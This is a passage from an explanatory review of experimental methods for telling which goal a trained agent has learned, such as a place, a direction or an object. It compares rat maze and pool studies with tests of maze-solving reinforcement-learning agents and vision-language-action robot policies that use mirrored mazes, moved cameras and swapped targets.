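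The results therefore also fit the idea that the rat seeks a place defined relative to the pool wall and uses the room only to tell which side of the pool is which. Hamilton and colleagues compare this with their earlier explanation, in which the rat takes its heading from the room and uses the wall to judge how far to go.

Hiding the wall can help distinguish the two explanations. If a rat takes its heading from the room, it should still set off the same way and only have trouble knowing where to stop. If the wall defines the place, the rat should set off in a different direction. In the nearly full pool, most rats headed somewhere else, which favours the pool as a reference frame.

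An experiment without swimming practice supports the same conclusion. The experimenters put 32 rats on the platform for two minutes at a time, in a room where the rats had never swum, and then moved the pool for half of them. Of those 16 rats, 12 went first to the platform's earlier position relative to the pool. They could hardly have learned which way to swim, but they could have seen where in the pool they were sitting. The preference was modest, however, and five of the 16 mostly circled the edge.

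Hiding the wall changed two things at once, because a lower wall also lets a rat see more of the room. A better test would make the wall invisible without changing the view of the room, then shift the pool and record which way the animal sets off. If it still headed for the position relative to the pool, the heading must have come from the room. If it headed for the old position in the room, the wall had defined the place. This is impossible with a real pool, since something has to stop the rat from climbing out. Hamilton and colleagues proposed testing people in a virtual pool, where an invisible edge can still limit movement. An experimenter can easily make the same change for a software agent by deleting the border from the agent's picture but leaving it in the simulation.

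### Food the rat no longer wants

Moving a maze shows where a rat goes, but not whether it goes there to get something. Psychologists test for this by devaluing the reward, for example by letting the rat eat its fill of the food beforehand. A rat that is acting to get the food should then change its behaviour, while a rat acting out of habit should carry on as before. The maze contains no food during the test, so the rat can't learn there that the food has become less rewarding.

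Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, combined this with a start from the opposite arm. They trained 24 rats to find chocolate pellets in a maze where the rats could reach the food either by going to the same place or by making the same turn. Each rat then took two tests from the opposite arm on separate days. It had free access to the pellets for an hour before one test and to its ordinary food for an hour before the other.

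After eating ordinary food, 14 rats went to the usual place and 10 made the usual turn. After eating the pellets, 6 went to the usual place and 18 made the usual turn. Going to the place, unlike making the turn, seems to have depended on wanting the food. Kosaki and colleagues therefore regard the turn as a habit and the choice of place as goal-directed.

The rats may instead have been avoiding the pellets. In a two-armed test, a rat that knows where the pellets are and wants to avoid them will go to the other arm, which is also where the trained turn leads. Kosaki and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same rats had only a mild preference for the place when they did want the pellets. They also tested rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that place learning depends on. Those rats relied on the turn whether or not they had already eaten the pellets, which is easier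 to explain as a habit than as avoidance.

The experiment does not separate place from direction because it uses the opposite start point. The rats that went to the usual place may have been running in the usual direction. Repeating the experiment with the maze shifted would show whether rats also become less inclined to run in a particular direction when the food becomes less appealing.

Devaluation is harder to reproduce with software agents. The policy in CoinRun receives a picture and no information about what the coin is worth, so setting the reward to zero in a test would not change its actions, whatever it had learned. An experimenter would first have to show each object's value on the screen and train the agent on other objects until it responded to the displayed values. If the screen then showed a value of zero for the coin and the agent still ran to the coin's old position, that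 would be evidence of a habit.

### Random spawn points

Starting a software agent from different spawn points is like releasing a rat from different sides of the pool. If spawn points vary during training, an agent can't succeed by repeating one sequence of moves or, as in Cheese in the Corner, by getting away from its start. If they vary only in the test, the results can show whether the agent had learned one of these strategies. But an agent that always started in one corner during training may get lost when it starts elsewhere, so a failure in such a test is harder to interpret.

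Random spawn points rule out a direction goal only if the reward is away from the edges, which was not the case in Cheese in the Corner. If the cheese were always on one square in the middle of the maze, an agent that went as far up and left as it could would run past it from most starts. An agent that learned to reach the middle square from all sides, and still went there when the cheese was gone, could not be following a single direction.

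The agent could still have learned a position relative to the maze or relative to the picture, and varying the spawn point does not show which. The Morris task has the same limitation, so Hamilton and colleagues had to move the pool.

### Shifted arenas and longer levels

An experimenter can shift a software agent's arena by drawing the same maze in a different part of the picture and filling the space around it with blank wall. An agent that seeks a fixed point in the picture will then go to the wrong square of the maze, while one that seeks a square relative to the maze will go to the right one. If that square is in a corner, an agent that goes as far as it can in one direction will also reach it. Shifting the arena therefore distinguishes seeking a place in the picture from seeking a place in the maze, but it may not distinguish seeking a place from following a direction.

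The published tests of the corner-seeking mice do not appear to include such a shift. Varying the size of the Procgen mazes does not replace it, because the agent also meets this variation in training. CoinRun centres the picture on the character, so moving the whole level and the character together would not change what the agent sees.

The pool experiments suggest testing the agent with the arena in a position it has not trained with, because it may have learned a separate answer for each familiar position. The shift also has to be visible in the agent's input. If the maze moves by two pixels in a picture that the game then shrinks, the agent may miss the change, as Horne's rats seem to have done.

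When the reward was at the edge of the arena, the experimenter can separate place from direction by extending the arena past the old corner or end wall, so that the old position is now somewhere in the middle. An agent with a place goal should stop there, while an agent with a direction goal should continue, as the CoinRun agent did when it passed through the permeable wall. But the old position could also mean the corner itself, and an agent that had learned to seek the corner, wherever it is, would also continue to the new end.

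One test can combine these changes. In the ten-cell corridor, the agent always started in cell 1 and the coin was always in cell 10. Suppose the agent sees a picture 20 columns wide, with this corridor in the first ten columns. The test corridor has 15 cells and begins three columns further right. The agent starts in cell 4, and the coin is in cell 2.

| What the agent learned | Where it should end up |
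|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Cell 2 |
| Reach column 10 of the picture | Cell 7 |
| Reach the tenth cell from the left-hand wall | Cell 10 |
| Press "right" nine times | Cell 13 |
| Keep going right | Cell 15 |
| Reach the right-hand wall | Cell 15 |

Each change separates a different pair of rows. Without the new start, pressing "right" nine times would lead to cell 10, as would seeking the tenth cell. Without the shift, column 10 of the picture would also be cell 10. Without the extra length, an agent that kept going right would also have to stop in cell 10. Only a wall that the agent can walk through would separate the last two rows.

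Changing so much at once makes the agent more likely to fail, since it has never seen a corridor this long or started in the middle of one. If it stopped in cell 12, none of the listed goals would explain why, and the experimenter would have to make the changes one at a time to find out which had affected it.

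## Separating the world from the picture by mirroring, rotating and moving the camera

An agent that heads for the top right could be following a direction defined by the maze, the picture or its own body. Experimenters can learn more about which one it uses by mirroring or rotating the level, or by moving the camera that supplies the picture. Shifting the arena sideways isn't enough, because the maze keeps the same orientation in the picture.

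### A policy without a fixed frame

Let g be a change such as a left-right reflection or a quarter turn. It moves everything in the level, and it also changes which action is the right one. After a left-right reflection, an agent that would have stepped right should step left. A policy is equivariant under g if its action in the changed level is the changed version of its original action:

policy(g · state) = g · policy(state)

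If the policy chooses its actions at random, the probabilities have to match in the same way, so "left" should be as likely in the reflected level as "right" was in the original.

An equivariant policy can still have a goal, as long as the goal moves with the level. Its goal can be to reach the coin, because the coin changes sides when the level is mirrored, but it can't be to go right, because the right-hand side of the picture stays where it is.

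Mirroring the ten-cell corridor moves cell i to cell 11 − i, so the agent starts in cell 10 and the coin lies in cell 1. An agent that seeks the coin walks nine steps left. An agent that learned to go right, to reach the right-hand side of the picture, or to press "right" nine times stays in cell 10, against the wall, so a single mirrored level distinguishes seeking the coin from all three alternatives.

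However, an agent that learned to get as far as possible from its start also walks left to cell 1. Both goals move with the level, so no reflection or rotation of the training level can separate them. Starting the agent in cell 4, with the coin still in cell 1, would separate them, because the coin-seeker would go left and the other agent would go right to cell 10.

### Which way to turn a maze

Some changes make better tests than others. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained started at the bottom left of each maze, with the cheese at the top right. The table shows where five changes would put the start and the cheese, and what an agent would do if it had learned to seek the top right of the picture.

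| Change | Start | Cheese | Agent that seeks the top right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right reflection | Bottom right | Top left | Crosses the maze to the top right |
| Quarter turn clockwise | Top left | Bottom right | Crosses the maze to the top right |
| Half turn | Top right | Bottom left | Stays near its start |
| Transposition (rows become columns) | Top right | Bottom left | Stays near its start |
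| Swapping start and cheese | Top right | Bottom left | Stays near its start |

In the last three cases, the agent starts in the corner it has learned to seek, so it would barely move, which an observer could easily mistake for confusion. The reflection and the quarter turn are more informative because the agent has to find its way to the wrong corner. Only the positions of the start and the cheese are new. The walls shouldn't cause much trouble, since the game removes them in random order and a reflected maze is as likely as the original.

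None of these changes shows whether an agent seeks a corner of the maze or a corner of the picture, because after a plain maze is turned, nothing in it marks the corner that used to be at the top right. A rat can use the surrounding room as a reference. For a software agent, the experimenter could paint one wall a different colour throughout training and then turn the maze. An agent that measures direction against the maze would go to the same corner relative to the painted wall, while one that measures it against the picture would still go to the top right.

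### Agents that always went left

*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this kind in a game called Simple Zelda. A character picks up a key on an open map and takes it to a door. The character starts in the middle, so moving away from the start doesn't favour either side. The key and door were always on the left in training and always on the right in testing.

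With an ordinary fixed view of the map, the agents won all their training levels and none of the 1,190 test levels. Recordings from early experiments showed that the agent had simply learned to go left.

They then tried three ways of making the view more agent-centred: moving the picture so that the character was always in the middle, turning it so that the character always faced up, and cropping it to the character's surroundings. When the picture is turned, the program also has to convert each of the agent's actions before carrying it out. For example, if the character faces right in the game, "up" in the agent's picture means "right" in the game.

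| View | Test levels won |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0% |
| Centred | 3.8% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% |
| Turned | 70.5% |
| Turned and centred | 49.0% |
| Turned, centred and cropped | 62.9% |

At first, even the agents with all three changes kept going left, although a picture that turns with the character shouldn't show which way left is. Ye and colleagues concluded that the agents could tell from the character, which looked slightly different depending on how far the program had turned it. They replaced the character with a plain square, and the results in the table come from agents trained that way.

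It's less clear that the better agents learned to seek the key. The map has no inner walls, the character starts in the middle facing a random direction, and the levels cover every arrangement of key and door on one side, so rotating a test level by 180 degrees should produce a training level. An agent whose view rotates as it turns should therefore find almost nothing new in the test, and 70.5% seems rather low. The rotating view may have helped mainly by showing the agent keys on every side during training.

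The benefit also varied between games. Agents that trained on five levels of a fuller version of Zelda, with walls and enemies, won 0.4% of new levels with the fixed view and 22.0% with all three changes. In a spaceship game, turning the picture without centring it reduced wins on new levels from 49.0% to 1.5%, and the agents also did much worse in training. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) found that a first-person view helped an agent generalize what it had learned about following instructions.

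If the picture always turns with the agent, rotating the level barely changes what the agent sees, so the agent will pass a rotation test whatever it has learned. For example, it may have learned only to turn left at the first junction, which is still correct after a rotation. Mirroring the level would reveal this, because the correct turn would then be to the right.

### A language model in turned mazes

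*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a larger set of such tests on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers made 300 mazes in five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the agent ten times in each. They then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start with the goal. All four changes preserve the maze's size, its wall density and the length of the shortest path.

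They found no significant difference in any measure. For the share of runs that reached the goal and the share of moves that were optimal, p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95, and the largest effect size was 0.11. They conclude that the agent responds to task-relevant information rather than to incidental features of a layout.

The result rules out a general advantage for the original mazes. If their goals had mostly been at the bottom right, and the agent had depended on that, its scores should have dropped when the goals moved. But if the goals were on either side equally often, a strong preference for one side could go unnoticed. Suppose an agent reaches 90% of goals on the right and 60% of goals on the left. Reflecting the mazes would lower its score by 30 points in half of them and raise it by 30 points in the other half. These changes would cancel out in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test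 the researchers used, which checks whether gains outweigh losses or the reverse. They could avoid this by taking only the mazes with the goal on the right and comparing them with their reflections.

Equal scores also don't show that the policy is equivariant. If a goal is three squares to the right and three squares down in an open maze, going right first is as good as going down first. An agent that always goes right first would make only optimal moves in both the original maze and the transposed one, but an equivariant policy would switch to going down first in the transposed maze. Testing for equivariance requires comparing the agent's moves in the two mazes square by square.

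The tests also can't show whether the agent had learned to seek a place or an object. The prompt names the letter G as the goal, and every change moved the G along with the walls. The agent had also never trained in mazes where the goal was always in one corner, so it had no habitual corner to return to. The result is better evidence that the agent can follow a stated goal in mazes of any orientation.

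### Turning the camera instead of the maze

Turning the camera upside down gives an agent the same picture as turning the maze upside down, but the actions work differently. In a turned maze, pressing "up" still moves the mouse up the picture. With a turned camera, pressing "up" moves it down the picture. The maze itself hasn't changed, so neither has the correct action. If c is a change of camera, a policy that copes with it perfectly satisfies

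policy(c · picture) = policy(picture)

This is invariance, meaning that the action stays the same, whereas equivariance requires the action to change along with the level.

An agent that finds cheese in the picture and moves towards it will fail this test, because it will walk away from the cheese when the camera is upside down. This may be why the agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit coloured spheres got stuck near the top of the map when they flipped its view. Turning the camera is therefore a poor way to identify a game agent's goal. Sliding the camera sideways disrupts the agent less, because every action still moves it the expected way in the picture.

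Camera tests are more useful with robots, whose cameras and bodies can move separately. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than from a reward, but the same ambiguity arises. If the camera and the robot stayed in the same place throughout the demonstrations, many rules for reaching the target would have worked equally well.

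### Moving the camera or moving the robot

Imagine that a robot, a camera and an object all lie along one line, with the robot's base at position b, the camera at c and the object at x. The picture shows how far the object is from the camera, x − c. The arm has to reach a distance of x − b from the base, and

x − b = (x − c) + (c − b).

The camera's position relative to the arm's base never changes during the demonstrations, so a policy can learn it as a constant. If the camera later moves 5 cm to the right, the object appears 5 cm further left in the picture and the arm reaches 5 cm too far left. If the base moves 5 cm to the right instead, the picture of the object doesn't change, so the arm makes the same movement as before and ends up 5 cm too far right. If both move 5 cm to the right, the two errors cancel and the arm reaches the object.

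| What the policy does | Camera moves | Base moves | Both move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the arm movement from training | Reaches object | Misses | Misses |
| Uses the picture and the old camera-to-base distance | Misses | Misses | Reaches object |
| Works out where the object is relative to its base | Reaches object | Reaches object | Reaches object |

*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-PoseShift, a benchmark that moves the camera and the robot's base separately. It extends LIBERO, an existing set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Moving the camera changes the main picture but not the objects, the correct movements or the view from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Moving the base changes the wrist view and every object's position relative to the robot, but the main picture barely changes because only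 the arm moves in it. In a third condition, both the camera and the base move, independently of each other, so the resulting errors don't usually cancel.

The researchers tested a public version of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 96.0% of episodes with nothing moved. With the largest shifts, of up to 10 cm and turns of up to 10 degrees for the camera and 15 degrees for the base, success fell to 82.5% when the camera moved, 74.0% when the base moved and 60.5% when both did. Smaller camera shifts didn't reduce success, which the researchers attribute partly to the wrist camera and partly to training on cropped and rotated images. The model evidently doesn't rely entirely on a fixed camera-to-base distance, or it would have missed more often.

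LIBERO normally records the arm's position and movements relative to the simulated world, where the object has the same coordinates however the base moves. A policy that had memorized those coordinates would still reach the object, so this convention would have hidden much of the problem. With it, the largest base shift lowered performance by 10.5 points, compared with 22.0 when Li and colleagues measured everything from the base, as a real robot has to.

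The researchers also ran four tasks on a real arm, including putting a slice of toast into a toaster that had stood in the same spot in every demonstration. To imitate a base shift, they moved the table, the toaster and the external camera together, 8 cm to one side and 6 cm away from the arm. In almost every such trial, the policy trained with the standard recipe reached for the toaster slot's old position. The toaster hadn't moved in the external camera's picture, so the policy was aiming at a place relative to its own base.

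The policy's failures after the base moved could have come from repeating a practised movement or from using the old camera-to-base distance. Moving only the camera distinguishes the two, because a repeated movement would still succeed. Across the four tasks, success fell from 92.5% to 60.0% when only the camera moved, so the policy can't have been repeating movements without regard to the picture. Success fell further, to 40.0%, when the base moved.

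### Policies that depend on the camera

Some policies depend far more on the camera's position. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests its policy on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that moves the camera much further, by up to 75 degrees around the table. Success fell from 88.6% to 9.8%. When the robot's starting position was changed instead, success was 59.9%.

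The policy's design helps explain the collapse. It receives a map of which parts of the picture contain the target and learns which arm movement goes with each part, but that pairing holds only for the training camera. The simulator supplied the target's exact outline, so the policy didn't have to recognize the target from a new angle. It still failed, which is good evidence that what it had learned was tied to the picture. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest converting the map into three-dimensional positions relative to the robot's base.

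The split is even clearer for the policy in *ΔWAM* (2026), which succeeded in 98.2% of ordinary LIBERO episodes, 96.2% with changed robot starting positions and only 60.9% with a moved camera. On a benchmark of two-armed tasks, it scored 81.4% with changed starts and 19.1% with a moved camera. Like a new spawn point, a changed start spoils a memorized sequence of movements but leaves the camera where it was relative to the robot's base. The policy must have learned more than a sequence, but what it learned works much better from the training viewpoint.

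Other policies show the opposite pattern. For example, π0-FAST scored 65.1% with a moved camera and 21.6% with changed starts, so it may depend more on practised movements. These scores are not a reliable way to rank models, though. The same table lists a camera score of 13.8% for another model, π0, and 61.0% for a rerun.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, blame part of the weakness on policies that express every movement in one fixed frame. Opening a drawer that faces left and opening one that faces the robot are similar actions, but they look unrelated in world coordinates. Their policy first predicts a rotation R, then chooses a movement in the rotated frame and converts it back:

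movement in the world = R × movement in the rotated frame

It scored 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with changed starts, compared with 59.7% and 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, a strong earlier model. It also scored higher under changed lighting, 98.3% compared with 85.8%. Changing the lighting doesn't move any frame, so the rotated frame may not account for the whole improvement.

### Unfamiliar pictures

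When a policy fails in a mirrored level or from a new camera view, the unfamiliar picture may have made it less capable, so it may not be pursuing a goal in the old frame of reference.

One control is to make the picture unfamiliar without moving any frame. The policy that fell to 9.8% with a moved camera still scored 88.1% with noisy images and 87.5% with new backgrounds, so it can handle some unfamiliar pictures. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since noise doesn't change the angle from which the camera views an object.

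A stronger control is to undo the shift. Li and colleagues used the true size of each shift to redraw the main picture as it would have looked from the old camera position and to convert the robot's coordinates to the old base position. With the standard training recipe, this correction raised success under the largest base shifts from 63.0% to 82.0% without retraining, close to the policy's 84.5% with nothing moved. The policy could still do the tasks, so most of those failures must have come from the shifted frame.

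The same correction helped less with the largest camera shifts, raising success from 67.5% to 75.0%. The redrawn pictures have gaps wherever the moved camera couldn't see, and these may account for some of the remaining failures. Retraining the policy on pictures with similar gaps raised success with the correction to 86.5%.

Li and colleagues also tried applying the wrong correction on the two real-robot tasks that needed the most precision. When they treated every shift as a camera movement, success was 55% if the camera had moved and 25% if the base had. When they treated every shift as a base movement, success was 30% and 65%, respectively. The choice of correction shouldn't have mattered so much if unfamiliar pictures were the whole problem.

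Experimenters can also retrain only the part of a policy that processes images. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a policy's visual features to new viewpoints this way. They trained 4.7 million parameters, about 1% as many as a more general method of retraining π0.5, and got a higher average success rate. The rest of the policy could evidently still handle the objects. But the retrained part may have learned the new camera-to-base distance as well as how objects look from the new angle, so this control can't show whether the policy had failed because it used the old frame of reference or because it recognized objects poorly.

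The most direct check is to record where the agent ends up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their mice on the proxy goal as well as the true one, and experimenters could do the same in a mirrored maze by counting arrivals at the old corner. For a robot, they could record where the gripper closes. A policy that still uses the old frame should miss by about the size of the shift and always to the same side, while a policy that has lost its skill should miss in a more scattered pattern.

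## Separating a remembered place from the object in view by swapping targets

When an agent returns to the reward's old place, it may have learned to go to that place, or it may be looking for the object and have failed to find it. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by swapping the rewarded object with another object. The agent then has something to pick up at the old place and can see the rewarded object somewhere else. The tests of this kind that best distinguished the two explanations in 2026 used robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models.

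These models mostly learn from demonstrations, so the results apply to reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy. But demonstrations can be as regular as a maze with a fixed reward. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, and Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that these use almost the same layout every time, so a policy could just remember where the soup always is.

### One change at a time

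LIBERO's test scenes barely differ from its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that changes one thing at a time: how the objects look, where they are placed, how the instruction is worded, what the task is, or the surroundings. Models that succeeded in over 90% of ordinary LIBERO episodes succeeded in almost none when the objects' positions or the task changed.

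Averaging over all five changes hides this. Singh and Kanjilal note that OpenVLA, an early open model, averages 52% on LIBERO-PRO without solving any of the position or task tests. A policy that repeats its training movements still succeeds when only the wording or the colour of an object has changed.

In the task test, the usual software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contains the old request. A policy could therefore be told to fetch the soup and then be marked as failing because it didn't fetch the cream cheese. Singh and Kanjilal cite a rerun in which π0.5's success rate on this test rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction.

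Zhou and colleagues also removed the object from the scene. When they told a model to pick up the missing salad dressing, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't check whether the object is there. But even an agent that wanted the salad dressing would have nowhere better to look than its usual place. A swap is a fairer test because the object is still in view.

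### Six models and a swapped target

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a swap test on six models. The researchers used five LIBERO tasks in which the arm has to pick up a grocery item, such as alphabet soup or butter, and put it in a basket. In the demonstrations, each requested item always stood in the same spot, which they call its training place. For the test, they swapped the item with another and left the instruction unchanged. They then recorded where the gripper first closed and attributed the closure to the nearest object.

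Five of the models closed the gripper at the training place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved item. The sixth, π0.5, closed it at the training place in 121 of 200 episodes, on the moved item in 42, and elsewhere in 37.

The five models reached the same spot nearly every time, so they were evidently not lost. Separate evidence suggests that π0.5 wasn't just confused either. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made small random changes to the model's weights and measured how much the predicted movements then disagreed, in order to use this disagreement as a warning of failure. A failed run scored higher than a successful one about 96% of the time in one set of tasks with changed positions, but only 64% of the time in the swapped grocery tasks (chance is 50%). Four other warning methods did worse.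 The model's internal processing is apparently much the same in failed and successful grocery runs, as one would expect if the arm is making a familiar reach to a familiar place.

### The same scene with a new request

If the arm goes to the old place after a swap, the test does not show whether the scene or the instruction sent it there. When the soup and another item are swapped in the soup scene and the model is told to pick up the soup, it may have learned that in a scene like this the arm goes to a certain spot, whatever the instruction. Or it may have learned that the word "soup" means a certain spot, whatever the scene. Either would send the arm to where the soup was during training.

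Zhang and colleagues separated a remembered place from the object in view by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it. Suppose the soup is in its usual place, A, and the instruction is to pick up the cream cheese, which was at B in its own demonstrations but is at C in this scene. A policy that follows the scene goes to A, one that associates the name with a place goes to B, and one that looks for the cream cheese goes to C.

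The table shows where the gripper first closed in five such combinations of scene and request.

| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual place (A) | Requested item's training place (B) | Requested item (C) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
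| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly went to the location used in the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly reports models that kept carrying out the original task after the instruction named a new target. The three π models mostly went to where the requested item had been in its own demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

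The new-request test alone can't rule out that OpenVLA-OFT has an object goal, because the soup is still at A and the arm may be going there to get it. The swap rules this out, because the same models went to the old place after the requested item had left it. Both tests are therefore needed to show that these models depend on a place and that the scene determines which one.

Neither group has a simple place goal, in which an agent always seeks one fixed position. The π models seem to have learned a place for each name. The tests also don't show whether a model has learned a spot on the table or a movement of the arm, because the robot's base didn't move. Moving the base, as in the tests with moved cameras and robots, would help distinguish the two.

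### Two routes through one model

The 42 episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved item suggest that it had also learned something about the object. Zhang and colleagues looked at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much one part of its input affects the processing of another. When they moved an object, the words naming it gave about 6.4 times as much attention to its new position as to an average part of the picture. In four of the other models, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. So π0.5 apparently still located the named object, even though the arm usually went elsewhere.

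Attention alone doesn't show that this information affects the arm, so the researchers blocked parts of the attention. In π0.5, the instruction can influence the arm's movements by two routes. It can affect how the model processes the picture, which helps to pick out the named object, or the part of the model that produces movements can use the instruction directly. The researchers repeated the swap test, blocking one route at a time.

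With neither route blocked, the gripper first closed on the moved item in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to 0. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64 and cut the number of closes at the training place from 119 to 61. The object and the remembered place therefore had competing influences on the arm within the same model. The same may be true of the maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, but the evidence there came mostly from which one it reached.

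When nothing had moved, the model usually reached the item with either route blocked. In a repeat with 250 episodes per condition, it reached the item 249 times without the direct route and 213 times without the route through the picture, so it is unlikely that blocking the picture route had just broken the model. In ordinary scenes both routes lead to the same place, so the demonstrations did little to train the model to favor one.

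The routes are not entirely separate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has already combined the instruction with information from the picture before the direct route uses it. So the direct route may carry some information about where things are now, and the route through the picture may carry some memory of where they used to be.

### Why 29 and not 42

The baseline of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 mainly because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter count. In LIBERO's grocery tasks, the requested items occupied only two places during training. In two of the five tasks, the swap moved the requested item to the other place, where the arm had often gone in other tasks. If the gripper closed there, the model might have found the item or might just have gone to another familiar spot, so the stricter count leaves these cases out.

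In the original run, this removed 14 of the 42 and left 28. When the researchers reran the unblocked model to compare it with the blocked versions, the counts were 43 and 29.

π0's results show why the stricter count matters. With the route through the picture blocked, π0 closed the gripper on the requested item 31 times, compared with none before, but all 31 cases came from the two doubtful tasks. In the other three, it never reached the item. Blocking the route had sent the arm to the other training place more often, and the requested item was sometimes there.

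The strict count also makes π0.5 look slightly worse than it was, because Zhang and colleagues divide by all 200 episodes even though only the 120 from the other three tasks could count as successes. Among those 120, π0.5 reached the moved item about 24% of the time, and about 53% of the time when the direct route was blocked.

### The first destination and the final score

Recording where the gripper first closes is more informative than recording whether the robot finishes the task. In the new-request test, a model that follows the scene and one that follows the instruction to an old place would both have success scores near zero, so these scores would not show that the models fail in different ways.

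A robot can also go to the right object and still fail. Without retraining π0.5, Zhang and colleagues strengthened the named object's influence on the arm and suppressed the direct route. When they swapped the orange juice with another item, the modified version's gripper closed on the juice first in all 50 episodes, but the robot completed the task in only 7. The 14% success rate therefore doesn't show how often the arm went to the right object.

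A success score can also overstate how often the arm goes to the object first. When the researchers moved a bowl 22.5 cm in another set of tasks, the ordinary π0.5 first closed its gripper on the bowl in only 2 of 10 episodes but completed the task in 5. In at least three episodes, it went wrong at first and recovered.

The first destination can also be misleading. Some of Whyte's rats first chose the arm of the maze at the old place, then spent most of the test in the other arm. It is safest to record the first destination, any later ones and the final result. Experimenters also need to check that the gripper was close to the object they counted as reached. Zhang and colleagues checked about 30,000 episodes they had counted as reaches, and the gripper was more than 15 cm from the object's centre in only 0.2% of them.

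Across ten grocery tasks, the modified π0.5 reached the swapped item first in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0% for the ordinary model, and task completion rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. So in many of its failures, the ordinary model must have had enough skill to do the task but used it in the wrong place. The modification didn't help with the swapped BBQ sauce, whose name didn't draw the model's attention to the right object in the first place, although it did help when the sauce had moved only 12 cm.

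### How far to move the object

Moving an object a short distance is a poor test of whether a robot has learned a place. If the arm goes to the old spot and the object is only a few centimetres away, the robot can correct its aim when it gets close. In one set of tasks where the old place was left empty, π0-FAST reached 80% of objects that had moved less than 20 cm, but 3% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. For π0.5 the figures were 100% and 24%. Someone who tested π0-FAST only with small moves might conclude that it had learned to seek the object.

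The distances also help explain a graph in the original LIBERO-PRO paper, which gives displacement in undefined units. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so these limits are 14 cm and 28 cm.

### Giving the policy the positions

Singh and Kanjilal built a policy, RageVLA, that handles moved objects much better. A separate part of the system finds the objects in the camera image and gives the policy their names and positions. The policy also receives the instruction and condensed information from the cameras. The table shows how often RageVLA and π0.5 completed grocery tasks when the requested item was moved along one axis of the tabletop.

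| Distance moved | RageVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| 7 cm | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| 14 cm | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 39.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 10.5% |

Along the other axis, RageVLA also did better at every distance, but its success rate fell to 49.5% at 28 cm. When the item swapped positions with another, RageVLA succeeded in 96.5% of episodes and π0.5 in 19.5%.

The list of positions may not be the only reason the two policies performed differently, because their training also differed. Singh and Kanjilal generated over 130,000 demonstrations with the objects in new places, while π0.5 had learned from the original layouts. They acknowledge that they did not test the list and the new demonstrations separately. They also argue that the list would help little without varied demonstrations. If the soup were always in the same place, its listed position would never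 change, and a policy could learn to ignore it.

Another experiment shows that RageVLA uses the list. In the list, the researchers gave each object another object's position, but they left the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though every object was in its usual place and a memorized movement would have worked. When they removed the list, success stayed at 96.5%. The policy therefore didn't need the positions in a familiar scene, but false positions made it fail more often.

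Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the policy follows the positions it receives. That is probably right, but they recorded only task success. The conflict between the list and the pictures might instead have disrupted the movement without sending the arm to the false position. Recording where the gripper first closed would settle which explanation is right, because a policy that follows the list should close the gripper at the position listed for the requested item.

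### Robots trained by reinforcement learning

Few tests of robot policies trained with reinforcement learning resemble the swap. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with further imitation, starting from OpenVLA. Their tests included new object positions, an object that moved partway through an episode, and a choice between two objects. Reinforcement learning did substantially better on the group of tests that covered new and changing positions. However, the object's position also varied during training, so a policy that always went to the same place would not have earned the full reward. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about what an agent learns when the reward never moves.

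*VLA-RFT* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning made a policy more robust in tests that included shifted objects. The objects were shifted rather than swapped, so no other object stood at the old place as an alternative.

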